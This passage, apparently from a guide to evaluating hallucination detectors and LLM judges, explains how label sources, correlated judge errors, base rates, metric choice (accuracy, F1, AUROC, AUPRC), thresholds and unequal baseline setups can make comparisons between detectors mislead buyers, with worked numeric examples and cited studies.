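Janiak and colleagues set out to measure how much ROUGE labels had flattered existing detectors. They used three sets of questions (NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD), each with roughly 4,000 questions, and answers from two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They scored six detectors against ROUGE labels with a threshold of 0.3, and then scored them again against labels from GPT-4o mini acting as a judge. On Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, the results were:

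| Method | What it measures | AUROC, ROUGE labels | AUROC, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | Spread of the model's internal activity | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | Variation in internal activity across repeated answers | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | How improbable the model found its own words, on average | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | How much repeated answers differ in meaning | 0.836 | 0.729 |
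| LN-entropy | Uncertainty across repeated answers, adjusted for length | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | Another measure of spread in internal activity | 0.628 | 0.508 |

With ROUGE labels, a rule that flags the longest answers beats every detector. With the judge's labels, length falls from first to fifth and semantic entropy rises from fifth to first. ROUGE labelled 7.8% of the answers correct and the judge labelled 39.0% of the same answers correct, so at least 31% of the labels changed.

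The study's headline figure, a drop of up to 45.9%, is perplexity's fall from 0.852 to 0.584 divided by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. It is the largest drop among the 36 comparisons. On Llama's answers, perplexity and semantic entropy scored slightly higher on average with the judge's labels than with ROUGE's. The choice of labels generally mattered less when the prompt included five example answers, probably because the models then wrote answers more like the references.

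Length still helped identify wrong answers when the judge supplied the labels. In the tests with example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, second only to semantic entropy at 0.732. For Llama, the variation in length reached 0.751, ahead of three of the six detectors. This conflicts with Santilli and colleagues' finding that length came last under such labels. Models may write more when they are wrong, which would make length a legitimate clue, or GPT-4o mini may have marked down long answers. Telling these explanations apart requires human labels.

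Janiak and colleagues had three people label 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. The judge's agreement with these human labels was 0.72 (kappa), and ROUGE's was 0.14. The published figures fit a sample in which the judge was right on 173 answers and ROUGE on 97. But the researchers had included many answers on which the judge and ROUGE disagreed, to study ROUGE's failures, and this exaggerates the difference between the two methods.

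Suppose the judge and ROUGE disagreed on 100 of the 200 answers, with the judge right on 88 of those and ROUGE on 12, and both were right on 85 of the other 100. ROUGE would then be right on 48.5% of the 200. If the two disagreed on only 20% of ordinary answers, and were as accurate as before both when they agreed and when they disagreed, ROUGE would be right about 70% of the time, while the judge would stay at about 86%. The judge is probably still the better labeller, as the random sample of 450 answers also suggests, but the two agreement rates don't describe ordinary answers.

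### How a judge's instructions affect its labels

A judge given the wrong instructions can reproduce ROUGE's bias. For *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected human labels of factual correctness for 900 answers, then had language models label the same answers with different prompts. One prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference answer contradicts or does not support. Another included an instruction to accept correct details that the reference doesn't mention.

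GPT-5.4's agreement with the human labels (kappa) ranged from 0.02 to 0.31 with the first prompt and from 0.62 to 0.78 with the second, depending on which model had written the answers. With the first prompt, it flagged 297 of Mistral's 300 answers, including 144 of the 147 sound ones. When references are short, this prompt makes GPT-5.4 more likely to flag long answers, because each detail missing from the reference counts as an unsupported claim. Removing such details from a set of answers reduced the share of sound answers flagged under the first prompt from 52.9% to 23.2%.

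Claude Opus 4.7 changed little between the two prompts, so the effect of the prompt depends on the judge and is hard to predict from the judge's general ability. ROUGE-L did worse than either judge did with the second prompt. It agreed best with people at thresholds between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the commonly used 0.3 or 0.5.

The way refusals are labelled can also favour one detector over another. Janiak and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as a hallucination, while the protocol for *CHORD* counts it as correct. Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions when its prompt included examples, so the opposite rule would have changed about a fifth of the labels. A detector that gives refusals high hallucination scores would look better under Janiak and colleagues' rule than under the *CHORD* rule.

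Comparisons of judges have the same weakness. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a correction for judges' preference for long answers. The correction helped on LLMBar, which has human labels. On Nectar, where the labels are GPT-4's rankings and GPT-4 rewards detail, the corrected judge found 52% of the top two answers, down from 58% before the correction. A developer who tested only on Nectar might have discarded a real improvement. However, the correction also made the judge worse on SummEval, where human scores rose with length, so a preference for longer answers is sometimes justified.

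### Labels from a contestant's own family

An evaluator is most likely to repeat errors in the labels when both come from the same model. If GPT-4o supplies the labels and is also one of the evaluators being tested, it will score close to 100% however many labels are wrong, and a better evaluator will lose a point each time it gives the right answer where the label is wrong. GPT-4o was also one of the evaluators tested on HaluBench, which was built partly using GPT-4o.

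*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on multiple-choice questions. It used the most accurate model from each company as the labeller and counted other models' answers as correct when they matched the labeller's. This overstated the accuracy of models that were less accurate than the labeller, especially those from the same company, because they shared some of its wrong answers. It understated the accuracy of models that were more accurate than the labeller. An older model is therefore a poor labeller for comparing newer judges, because it underrates the best of them.

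Choosing a labeller from another company avoids only some of the shared errors. On one collection, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. After allowing for accuracy, coming from the same company raised that rate by about 2 percentage points on that collection and 7 on another. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies.

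Using a panel of judges doesn't help as much as one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on 1,000 items, each with labels from 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The nine judges together gave about as much information as two independent judges would. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9% of the time. If these labels are used to compare judges or detectors, such errors favour any judge or detector that resembles the panel.

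Labellers can also overrate answers from models in their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this in GPT and Claude judges, after adjusting for answer quality, but not in Llama or Mistral judges. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found it in every family tested. Adjusting for the probability each judge assigned to the wording shrank that effect by 61%, so much of it may come from a preference for familiar text. A judge under test may have the same preference as the labeller, and will then agree with the labeller's mistakes.

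It is safest when the labeller, the judges or detectors being compared, and the models that wrote the answers come from different families. In the human check by Santilli and colleagues, a Qwen model wrote all 450 answers and the judge was also a Qwen model. The judge agreed well with people on those answers, but it might not on answers from other families.

### Testing whether the ranking depends on the labels

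The most important safeguard is to have people label a random subset of the test items. A claimant should compare the evaluators on this subset as well as report how accurate the automatic labels are. In the example with A and B, a random 200 items would contain about 20 wrong labels, of which A would repeat about 2 and B about 16. Each extra wrong label that B repeats shifts the gap by two items in B's favour, so the 14 extra ones shift it by 28 items out of 200, or 14 points. The claimant can subtract this estimated shift from the gap on the full test set, as in prediction-powered inference.

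Automatic labels save less human work than you might expect from their low price. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's labels can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

Automatic labels should come from unrelated sources. Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest using tasks such as mathematics or code where possible, because a program can check the answers exactly. If language models must supply the labels, the claimant should leave out any model family with a member in the test and check the rest for favouritism. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that give in to a user's mistaken claims, used judges from three families to label every item, then tested whether each judge treated its own family differently. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a study of AI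 models' personality traits, repeated the labelling with a judge from a second family and found significant family-specific differences in 17 of 40 comparisons for Gemini and 13 of 40 for Claude.

The claimant should also publish the ranking under each labeller separately. Ielanskyi and colleagues showed how much a method's ranking can improve when someone chooses the labeller that most favours it. Perplexity was among the top three methods in 12.5% of cases under an average of several judges, but in 44.4% under the most favourable labeller. For answer length, the figure rose from 31.2% to 56.2%. They recommend calculating each detector's AUROC under several judges and averaging the results. With four judges, this roughly halves the variation that comes from relying on one. Averaging can't remove errors that all the judges share, so the human-labelled subset is still necessary.

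The simple length rule used to check a dataset for shortcuts can also help check the labels. If it scores above the detectors under one labeller and below them under another, as it did on NQ-Open, one of the labellers is probably responding to length. When two labellers rank the evaluators differently, the ranking on the human-labelled subset should be used. If that subset is too small to separate the evaluators, the claimant has to label more items or withdraw the claim.

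## Base rates, thresholds and the choice of metric

Even with perfect labels, which of two detectors is better can depend on how common faults are. Suppose detector A flags 90% of faulty answers and passes 90% of sound ones, while detector B flags 70% of faulty answers and passes 98% of sound ones. On a test set in which half the answers are faulty, A leads on accuracy (90% to 84%) and on F1 (0.90 to 0.81). If the detectors check a chatbot that gets 2% of its answers wrong, B leads on accuracy (97% to 90%) and on F1 (0.52 to 0.26).

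Of 10,000 answers from the chatbot, 200 are faulty. A flags 180 of the faulty answers and 980 sound ones. B would have flagged 140 faulty answers and 196 sound ones. At this base rate, B leads on accuracy (97.4% to 90.0%) and on F1 (0.52 to 0.26), although neither detector has changed. Buyers often face this situation because faults are expensive to find, so researchers build test sets with a much higher proportion of faults than ordinary use produces.

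### How precision depends on the base rate

The earlier formula for a judge's observed failure rate adds its true flags to its false ones. With r as the base rate and 1 − specificity as the false-alarm rate, precision is the true flags divided by that total:

precision = sensitivity × r / [sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)]

At a base rate of 2%, this gives 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or 15.5%, for A and 0.014 / (0.014 + 0.0196), or 41.7%, for B. Dividing true flags by false flags gives a simpler formula:

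true flags / false flags = [sensitivity / (1 − specificity)] × [r / (1 − r)]

The first bracket depends only on the detector and is 9 for A and 35 for B. The second depends only on the answers, so it is the same for both detectors. B therefore has higher precision than A at every base rate, even though B's own precision varies with the base rate, from 42% to 97% in the table below.

| Base rate | Precision, A | Precision, B | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | F1, A | F1, B |
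|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15.5% | 41.7% | 90.0% | 97.4% | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 10% | 50.0% | 79.5% | 90.0% | 95.2% | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 25% | 75.0% | 92.1% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 90.0% | 97.2% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The ranking by accuracy does change with the base rate r, the share of answers that are faulty. A catches 20 more of every 100 faulty answers, and B wrongly flags 8 fewer of every 100 sound ones, so A's lead in accuracy is 0.20r − 0.08(1 − r). The two are equally accurate when r is 0.08 / 0.28, or about 29%. The ranking by F1 changes at about 21%. Between those two base rates, B is more accurate and A has the higher F1, so someone could truthfully claim that either one is better by choosing which metric to report.

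A change in the base rate can reverse which of two detectors has the higher F1. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested tools that check scientific papers for hallucinated references. GPT-5.1 caught 83.7% of the hallucinated references but also flagged 41.1% of the valid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught only 47.6% and flagged 5.0% of the valid ones. On the main test set, where 54% of references were hallucinated, GPT-5.1 had the higher F1 (0.766 to 0.627). If 2% were hallucinated, Gemini would have the higher F1 (about 0.24 to 0.08), with a precision of 16.3% compared with 4.0% for GPT-5.1.

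The 2% rate of hallucinated references that Kim, Brendel and Reizinger treat as realistic for a conference is probably too high. They cite an audit by the AI-detection company GPTZero that found hallucinated references in 53 of 4,841 accepted papers, or about 1%. Since a paper has dozens of references, the rate per reference must be much lower, unless the audit missed most hallucinated references. At a rate of 0.5%, Gemini's precision would be below 5%.

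A low false-alarm rate does not guarantee high precision. A lookup of each reference's DOI, the permanent identifier publishers assign, had a false-alarm rate of 4.3%, even lower than Gemini's. But it caught only 21.8% of the hallucinated references, so its precision at a 2% base rate would be 9.4%.

These conversions all assume that a detector's sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the base rate changes. *Artificial Intelligence and Statistics*, a commentary on medical prediction, describes the two as independent of the event rate "at least in theory". In practice, a new setting usually changes the material as well as the base rate. On papers from 2021 to 2023, Gemini 2.5 Pro's sensitivity was 9.5 times its false-alarm rate, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 6.1 times. On papers from 2024 and 2025, Gemini's false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 25%, while Sonnet's stayed at about 12%. Gemini's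 ratio fell to 2.5 and Sonnet's rose to 6.8, so Sonnet became the more precise of the two, which no formula could have predicted from the older papers.

### Judges that accept almost everything

When faults are rare, a judge can reach high accuracy while missing most of them. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 language models judge feedback that models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

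Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any judge. The next table applies these rates to 1,000 pieces of feedback, of which 75 are invalid, and adds an imaginary judge that accepts everything:

| Judge | Invalid feedback caught | Valid feedback rejected | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 75 | 0 of 925 | 92.5% | 50.0% |
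| Catches 25%, accepts 96% | 19 of 75 | 37 of 925 | 90.7% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 of 75 | 150 of 925 | 81.5% | 68.7% |

Accuracy ranks the judges in the reverse order of balanced accuracy, putting the judge that checks nothing first. F1 has the same problem if the claimant treats valid feedback as the positive class, with the three judges scoring 0.96, 0.95 and 0.89. Jain and colleagues use this convention, so what they call the true negative rate is sensitivity to faults. Readers have to check which class each paper treats as positive before comparing figures across papers.

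These results come from one task and from judges no newer than mid-2025, so current judges may be less agreeable. The table also doesn't prove that Gemini was the best choice. Gemini caught 21 more pieces of invalid feedback than the typical judge but also rejected 113 more valid ones, which may or may not be worthwhile.

Combining the judges helped somewhat. A majority vote of the 14 caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four judges objected caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The number of objections needed to reject feedback acts as a threshold, like the cutoff on a detector's score, and lowering it catches more faults.

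### Cutting false alarms at MagicSchool

MagicSchool AI, which makes AI tools for schools, had the opposite problem. It runs 21 evaluators, each of which looks for one fault in its products' responses, such as a mishandled safety concern or a false claim. Staff review the flagged responses, and nearly all of them were fine. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team made flags harder to raise. For most evaluators, the same judge now assesses a response up to five times and flags it only if it fails every time. The team also chose a judge model for each evaluator separately and rewrote many of the instructions so that only clear or pervasive faults count.

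On a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while the number of confirmed faults among them rose from 24 to 43. Precision rose from 0.6% to 49%, and false flags fell by 99%. Precision started so low because faults were rare. Reviewers confirmed only a few dozen across the evaluators' roughly 52,000 verdicts, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 520 false flags, far more than the number of confirmed faults.

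Running the judge several times helped less than one might expect. If a judge has a 2% false-alarm rate and its mistakes are independent across runs, three runs will all wrongly fail the same response only 0.0008% of the time. But in an early trial with three evaluators, going from one run to three cut flags by only about 40%, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Rohlfs and colleagues think most of the improvement came from the rewritten instructions.

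There is strong evidence that precision rose, but much weaker evidence that the evaluators still catch real faults. Before the change, reviewers used fixed rules to dismiss many of the flags, whereas afterwards people checked every one. If the rules wrongly dismissed 2% of the 3,978 flags counted as false, the old evaluators had found about 80 more real faults than the 24 recorded, and the number found fell to 43 after the change. Precision would still have risen from under 3% to 49%. Of the 43 confirmed faults, 30 were malformed or truncated responses, and only 13 of the other 58 flags were correct, a precision of 22%.

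Nobody labelled the unflagged cases, so the evaluators' sensitivity on the benchmark is unknown. Rohlfs and colleagues instead wrote 570 synthetic examples of severe failures, and the new evaluators caught all of them. Each evaluator had only 12 to 79 examples, and a perfect score on 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. The team kept only examples that people found unmistakable and that several language-model judges recognised as failures, so a score near 100% was almost guaranteed. They acknowledge that this test does not measure how many moderate or borderline failures the evaluators miss. They also chose the evaluators' settings on the same benchmark they used to report results, so precision in live use could be lower.

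### Weighing misses against false alarms

Whether fewer false alarms are worth more missed faults depends on what each costs. The expected cost per answer is:

cost = (cost of a miss) × (1 − sensitivity) × r + (cost of a false alarm) × (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

At a 2% base rate, A catches 40 more faults than B per 10,000 answers and raises 784 more false alarms, or 19.6 for each extra fault. A is therefore the better choice if a miss costs more than 19.6 times as much as a false alarm. The same reasoning shows when to use neither:

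| Cost of one miss, in false alarms | Cheapest option at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | No detector |
| 1.4 to 19.6 | B |
| 19.6 to 441 | A |
| Above 441 | Flag every answer |

A shop's chatbot might belong in the second row and a hospital's in the third. The claimant can publish such a table without knowing how bad each kind of error is for any buyer, and each buyer can find their own row. At a base rate of 50%, A becomes the better choice once a miss is 0.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

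Every metric that reduces a detector's performance to one number gives some relative weight to misses and false alarms. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that accuracy weights them equally. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of them, although the two errors are equally harmful in few applications.

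Balanced accuracy also weights the two kinds of error. At a base rate of r, it treats a miss as (1 − r) / r times as bad as a false alarm, which is 49 times as bad when r is 2%. This weighting cancels the effect of the base rate, so A beats B on balanced accuracy at every base rate. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends the metric for choosing a judge that will compare models' failure rates. In that use, balanced accuracy determines how much the judge's observed failure rate changes when the true rate changes.

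Collot and colleagues give an example in which two judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained one. The first judge found 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, and the second found 47 and raised 69. The second judge scores higher on accuracy and F1, and the first scores higher on balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues call the first judge superior, which is right for comparing failure rates. For a company that wants to block violations, the first judge is superior only if missing a violation is worse than raising four false alarms, because it finds 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms.

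F1 can favor the worse detector even when we know how harmful each kind of error is. In *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, Assel and Vickers (2025) consider doctors who would biopsy up to ten patients to find one cancer, which implies that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Assel and Vickers compare tests by net benefit, the share of patients with a correctly detected cancer minus one-ninth of the share with a false alarm.

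When 20% of patients have cancer, a test with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity has the highest F1 of the four tests compared (0.60). Its net benefit is 0.12 − 0.08/9 = 0.111, the same as giving everyone a biopsy. A test with 99% sensitivity and 47% specificity has an F1 of only 0.48 but a net benefit of 0.151.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random faulty answer as more likely to be faulty than a random sound one, so it doesn't depend on the base rate. Researchers often choose it for this reason. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark covering 16 ways of detecting hallucinations, uses it as the main metric, and *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) prefers it to accuracy. Its drawback is that it summarises performance over all thresholds, while a company runs its detector at one.

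An ROC curve shows a detector's sensitivity at every possible false-alarm rate, and AUROC is the area under it. If A and B return only yes or no, each curve consists of two straight lines and the area equals balanced accuracy, so A scores 0.90 and B 0.84. Suppose the company can tolerate a false-alarm rate of only 2%. B meets this limit and catches 70% of faults. To meet it with A, the company would have to act on only a random fifth of A's flags, which would catch 18% of faults. B's curve is higher at false-alarm rates below about 8%, and A's is higher above that. A has the higher AUROC because most of the area comes from false-alarm rates above 8%, which are well over the company's limit.

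A detector with a high AUROC can still have modest sensitivity at a usable threshold. A monitor for AI agents in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of its targets at a threshold certified for 5% false alarms. Two detectors with the same AUROC can also behave very differently in ordinary use. In the tests by Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 had almost identical AUROCs (0.739 and 0.741), but Gemini wrongly flagged 10% of valid references and DeepSeek 62%.

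Flores and colleagues also describe an objection to AUROC by the statistician David Hand. When a detector's scores are accurate probabilities, AUROC amounts to an average over many assumptions about how harmful a miss and a false alarm are, and the detector's own scores determine how much weight each assumption gets. The weights can therefore differ between two detectors in the same comparison, although the harm each error does to the buyer doesn't depend on which detector they install.

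A common alternative is the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). This curve shows precision at each level of sensitivity. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) identifies 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better when one class is rare, and argues that the claim is wrong. It proves that correcting any misordered neighbouring pair of answers raises AUROC by the same amount, while AUPRC rises more when the pair has high scores. AUPRC therefore suits a team that will check only the most suspicious answers, whatever the base rate. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for someone who must miss as few faults as possible.

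*Resolving power* (2023) notes that the two metrics always agree when one detector's curve lies above the other's throughout, so a disagreement is a sign that the curves cross. It also warns that AUPRC is imprecise on small test sets, especially when faults are rare.

AUPRC is hard to interpret without the base rate, because random guessing gives an AUPRC about equal to the base rate. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), 76.5% of one medical model's answers were hallucinated. A detector called RadFlag had an AUPRC of 73% on those answers, which is worse than guessing. Its AUROC was 0.37, also below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

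If the buyer knows how many false alarms they can handle, the most direct measure is sensitivity at that false-alarm rate. A team that can review 200 wrongly flagged answers in every 10,000 should compare detectors at a rate of about 2%. This measure doesn't depend on the base rate, and it works even when the detectors' ROC curves cross, because it compares only one point on each. But the detector that wins at 2% may lose at 5%, so a claimant with many kinds of customer should report sensitivity at several false-alarm rates.

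Testing whether a detector meets a very low false-alarm limit also requires very accurate labels. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model with web search to label names, dates and other details as supported or hallucinated. In a check with deliberately inserted errors, the model found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. At those rates, if 10% of details were hallucinated, about 2.5% of the details labelled as supported would actually be hallucinated. A perfect detector would flag them and appear to have a 2.5% false-alarm rate, so nobody could use those labels to show that a detector stays below 2%.

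### Restating a comparison for real use

1. **Estimate the base rate where the evaluator will run.** The labelled random sample from the intended use can supply this estimate, but only roughly when faults are rare. If 6 of 300 answers are faulty, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.3%.

2. **Report sensitivity and specificity for both evaluators, with the counts behind them.** State which class counts as positive. Anyone can then calculate the other threshold-based metrics for any base rate, which is impossible from an accuracy or F1 score alone. If the evaluators produce scores, publish their ROC curves too, so that readers can see whether they cross.

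3. **Recalculate the results over the whole plausible range of base rates.** From 0.7% to 4.3%, A's precision runs from 6% to 29% and B's from 20% to 61%. The cost of a miss at which A becomes the better choice falls from about 57 false alarms to 9. A buyer who puts that cost at 100 should choose A anywhere in the range, and one who puts it at 5 should choose B. At 20, the buyer needs a better estimate of the base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) reports precision at a stated base rate in this way, and *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports results for 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%.

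4. **Set thresholds on data that plays no part in the test.** Someone who tries many thresholds on the test set and keeps the best one will benefit from chance, and a rival with a fixed threshold will not. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* uses the training data instead, and sets its main threshold at the score that 80% of the attacks there exceed. If scores are accurate probabilities, the cheapest threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss, or 5% when a miss is 19 times as costly. But the probabilities must be accurate at the base rate in use. A score of 0.5 that was accurate on a half-faulty test set means only a 2% chance of a fault when 2% of answers are faulty.

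5. **Measure the error rates again whenever the underlying model changes.** At MagicSchool, a supplier's upgrade to one judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the products had not become less accurate. A change can also happen without an announcement. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger ran Claude Opus 4.7 on the same references with the same prompt in May and September 2026, and its false-alarm rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4%.

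## Giving every evaluator in the comparison a fair setup

A claimant can choose good data, accurate labels and a suitable metric and still mislead buyers, even unintentionally, by running the competitors badly. A team may spend months on its own evaluator and an afternoon on each of the others, running them with a hastily written prompt, a default threshold or an outdated model.

The choice of comparison model alone can decide the result. On JudgeBench, Li and colleagues measured accuracies of 78.6% for JEV, 71.7% for GPT-4.1 and 88.9% for GPT-5.2. A seller could truthfully claim that JEV beats an OpenAI model by about 7 points without mentioning that a newer one beats JEV by about 10.

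### Worked examples in the prompt

Few-shot prompting means including a few solved cases in the prompt. Seo and colleagues, whose relabelling changed a ranking of fact-checkers, also measured how much this helps. They gave twelve language models the same nine examples, three for each verdict (the document supports the statement, does not support it, or contradicts it). All but one improved, and o1 rose from a macro F1 of 85.4 to 88.7, the highest of any evaluator in the study. Earlier studies, including the one that introduced MiniCheck, had compared their detectors only with models that were given no examples.

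Leaving examples out of a model's prompt can reverse a result. The team's own detector, ClearCheck, scored 83.8. Llama 3.3 70B, which is almost nine times as large, scored 78.1 without examples and 84.8 with them, so ClearCheck wins by 5.7 points in the first case and loses by 1 point in the second.

The results table for ClearCheck also understates one competitor. It lists Qwen 2.5 32B's few-shot score as 81.2, which is actually the model's score without examples. Another table in the paper lists the few-shot score as 83.9, and the results for each group of data fit that figure. The results table shows ClearCheck 2.6 points ahead of Qwen, but with the higher figure the two are level.

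Including examples in the prompt mattered more than which examples were used. GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets of nine examples, compared with 83.3 without any. The examples probably help by showing a model how strict to be. With them, o1 classified about 60% of the ambiguous statements as supported, down from 85% and close to MiniCheck's 56%. MiniCheck had learned how strict to be from 35,000 training examples, so giving another model nine in its prompt is hardly an unfair advantage.

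Adding examples to the prompt can also lower a judge's accuracy, as it did by about a point for one judge on TRIVIA+. The claimant should try the prompt with and without examples on data not used in the test.

### A competitor rebuilt from its publication

Patronus AI's *Benchmarking*, a page of the company's product documentation, compares its hallucination evaluator with three competing tools on two tests of 100 items each:

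| Evaluator | HaluEval | Factual Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Patronus AI's evaluator | 87% | 93% |
| Galileo ChainPoll (GPT-3.5) | 72% | 59% |
| Braintrust (ragas) | 71% | 63% |
| LangChain's evaluator (GPT-4) | 47% | 77% |

Chance is a poor explanation for the gap between 87% and 72%. Suppose both evaluators judged the same 100 items and never got the same one wrong. Patronus AI's evaluator would then be right on 28 items that ChainPoll got wrong, and ChainPoll would be right on 13 that Patronus AI's evaluator got wrong. If the two were equally good, each of these 41 items would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 28 to 13 would occur only about 3% of the time. If they got some of the same items wrong, the gap would be even less likely to arise by chance.

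According to a footnote, the 72% comes from a version of ChainPoll that Patronus AI rebuilt from Galileo's published work, without access to Galileo's interface. So the table doesn't show how Galileo's actual product would have done, although the column carries its name. The rebuilt version also ran on GPT-3.5. Elsewhere on the same page, GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 62.2% on HaluEval questions and GPT-4o scores 87.9%. That 26-point difference is larger than the gap between Patronus AI's evaluator and its version of ChainPoll. If Galileo's product also used GPT-3.5 at the time, the choice was fair, but a buyer learns little from the result about today's product.

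GPT-4 scored 47% on HaluEval through LangChain's evaluator, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 86.0% in the page's other table. If half the items were hallucinated, 47% is no better than guessing. A capable model that does this badly has probably received the wrong inputs or instructions, and the claimant should find out why before publishing.

The page prints one of its baseline prompts in full, so readers can see how weak it is. The prompt limits GPT-4's answer to a 1 or a 0, gives no examples and leaves no room for written reasoning. GPT-4 scored 70% with it, and Patronus AI's evaluator scored 90%. The page doesn't include the prompt for another baseline, described as GPT-4 with "rigorous prompting".

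### Thresholds, failed outputs and changing models

A default threshold can make a good detector look useless. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) describes a model that scores every faulty case 0.40 and every sound one 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 separates them perfectly, but the usual default of 0.50 misses every faulty case.

Saha tested six decision models, including JEV, on 100 records from an apartment-leasing agent. Tuning the threshold helped some models much more than others, so comparing them all at a threshold of 0.50 would have disadvantaged the models that benefited most from tuning. Five-fold cross-validation avoids this problem. The tester divides the labelled cases into five parts, chooses each model's threshold on four, measures the result on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. Every model gets the same five parts.

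Some judges also return output that a program cannot read. Li and colleagues required a verdict and a probability for every option, and counted any failure to supply them as a wrong answer. Under that rule, Qwen3.6 27B scored 72.3% on JudgeBench, behind JEV's 78.6%, but it scored 87.5% on the roughly 290 of 350 pairs for which it returned valid output.

A company that gets no verdict on one pair in six has a real problem, so the failures should count against Qwen to some extent. But most of Qwen's failures across all the tasks were formatting errors, which an engineer could often fix with a retry or a clearer instruction. The 87.5%, which leaves out the failed pairs, could be too generous, since a model may fail more often on difficult pairs. If Qwen had guessed on those pairs, it would have scored about 81%, slightly ahead of JEV. The claimant should publish the score with and without the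 failed pairs, report the number of failures, and give every evaluator the same number of retries.

Hosted models can change during a test. Researchers need to repeat some requests immediately to tell whether a model has been updated or just gives inconsistent answers. Seven of JEV's 350 decisions on JudgeBench differed between two rounds of data collection, although the number it got right changed by only one. JEV had given the same decision in all 96 immediate repeats of earlier requests, so ordinary variation between runs may not explain the differences. Some other models vary more. For example, GPT-OSS 120B changed its decision in 8 of 91 repeats.

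Dated version names help where they exist. Seo and colleagues list them for five of the six closed models they tested, but give only "gemini-2.0-flash" for Google's model.

### One prompt for all, or the best prompt for each

A single shared prompt leaves the claimant less room to favour one judge. It also matches the situation of a developer who wants to swap models without changing the rest of the system. But whoever writes the prompt often tries it out on one of the judges being compared. Bennett (2026), in *Decision model benchmark*, compared eight decision models for Arize, a company that sells evaluation tools. The leaders were close on accuracy but differed in their sensitivity to question wording, so a different wording could have changed their order.

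A shared output format can also favour one evaluator. Li and colleagues required every judge to give a verdict without writing out its reasons, which is how JEV always answers. GPT-6 can reason before it answers, but GPT-4.1 has no separate reasoning step, so its 71.7% may understate how well it can do when allowed to explain first.

The argument for using each evaluator's best prompt is that a serious buyer would use it. dbt Labs' *building a better data agent benchmark*, which is about AI data analysts, imagines a vendor whose product came eighth objecting that the benchmark left out the product's own system for supplying business context. dbt Labs agrees that this is a good point. A test of a product should include the features that customers pay for.

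If the claimant tries 50 prompts for their own judge and two for each rival, their judge may win only because it was tuned more. Reporting the best of many attempts also inflates its score, which is a separate problem.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the criteria the same and adapt their form to each evaluator. Saha gave all six models the same definition of a failure but restructured it for JEV. Whoever runs the comparison can then allow each evaluator the same number of prompt attempts on the same development data, and also report the results with a shared prompt. If the shared prompt produces a different ranking, it is still justified to claim that an evaluator is better "with the recommended prompt", but not that it is the better model.

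### Equal budgets

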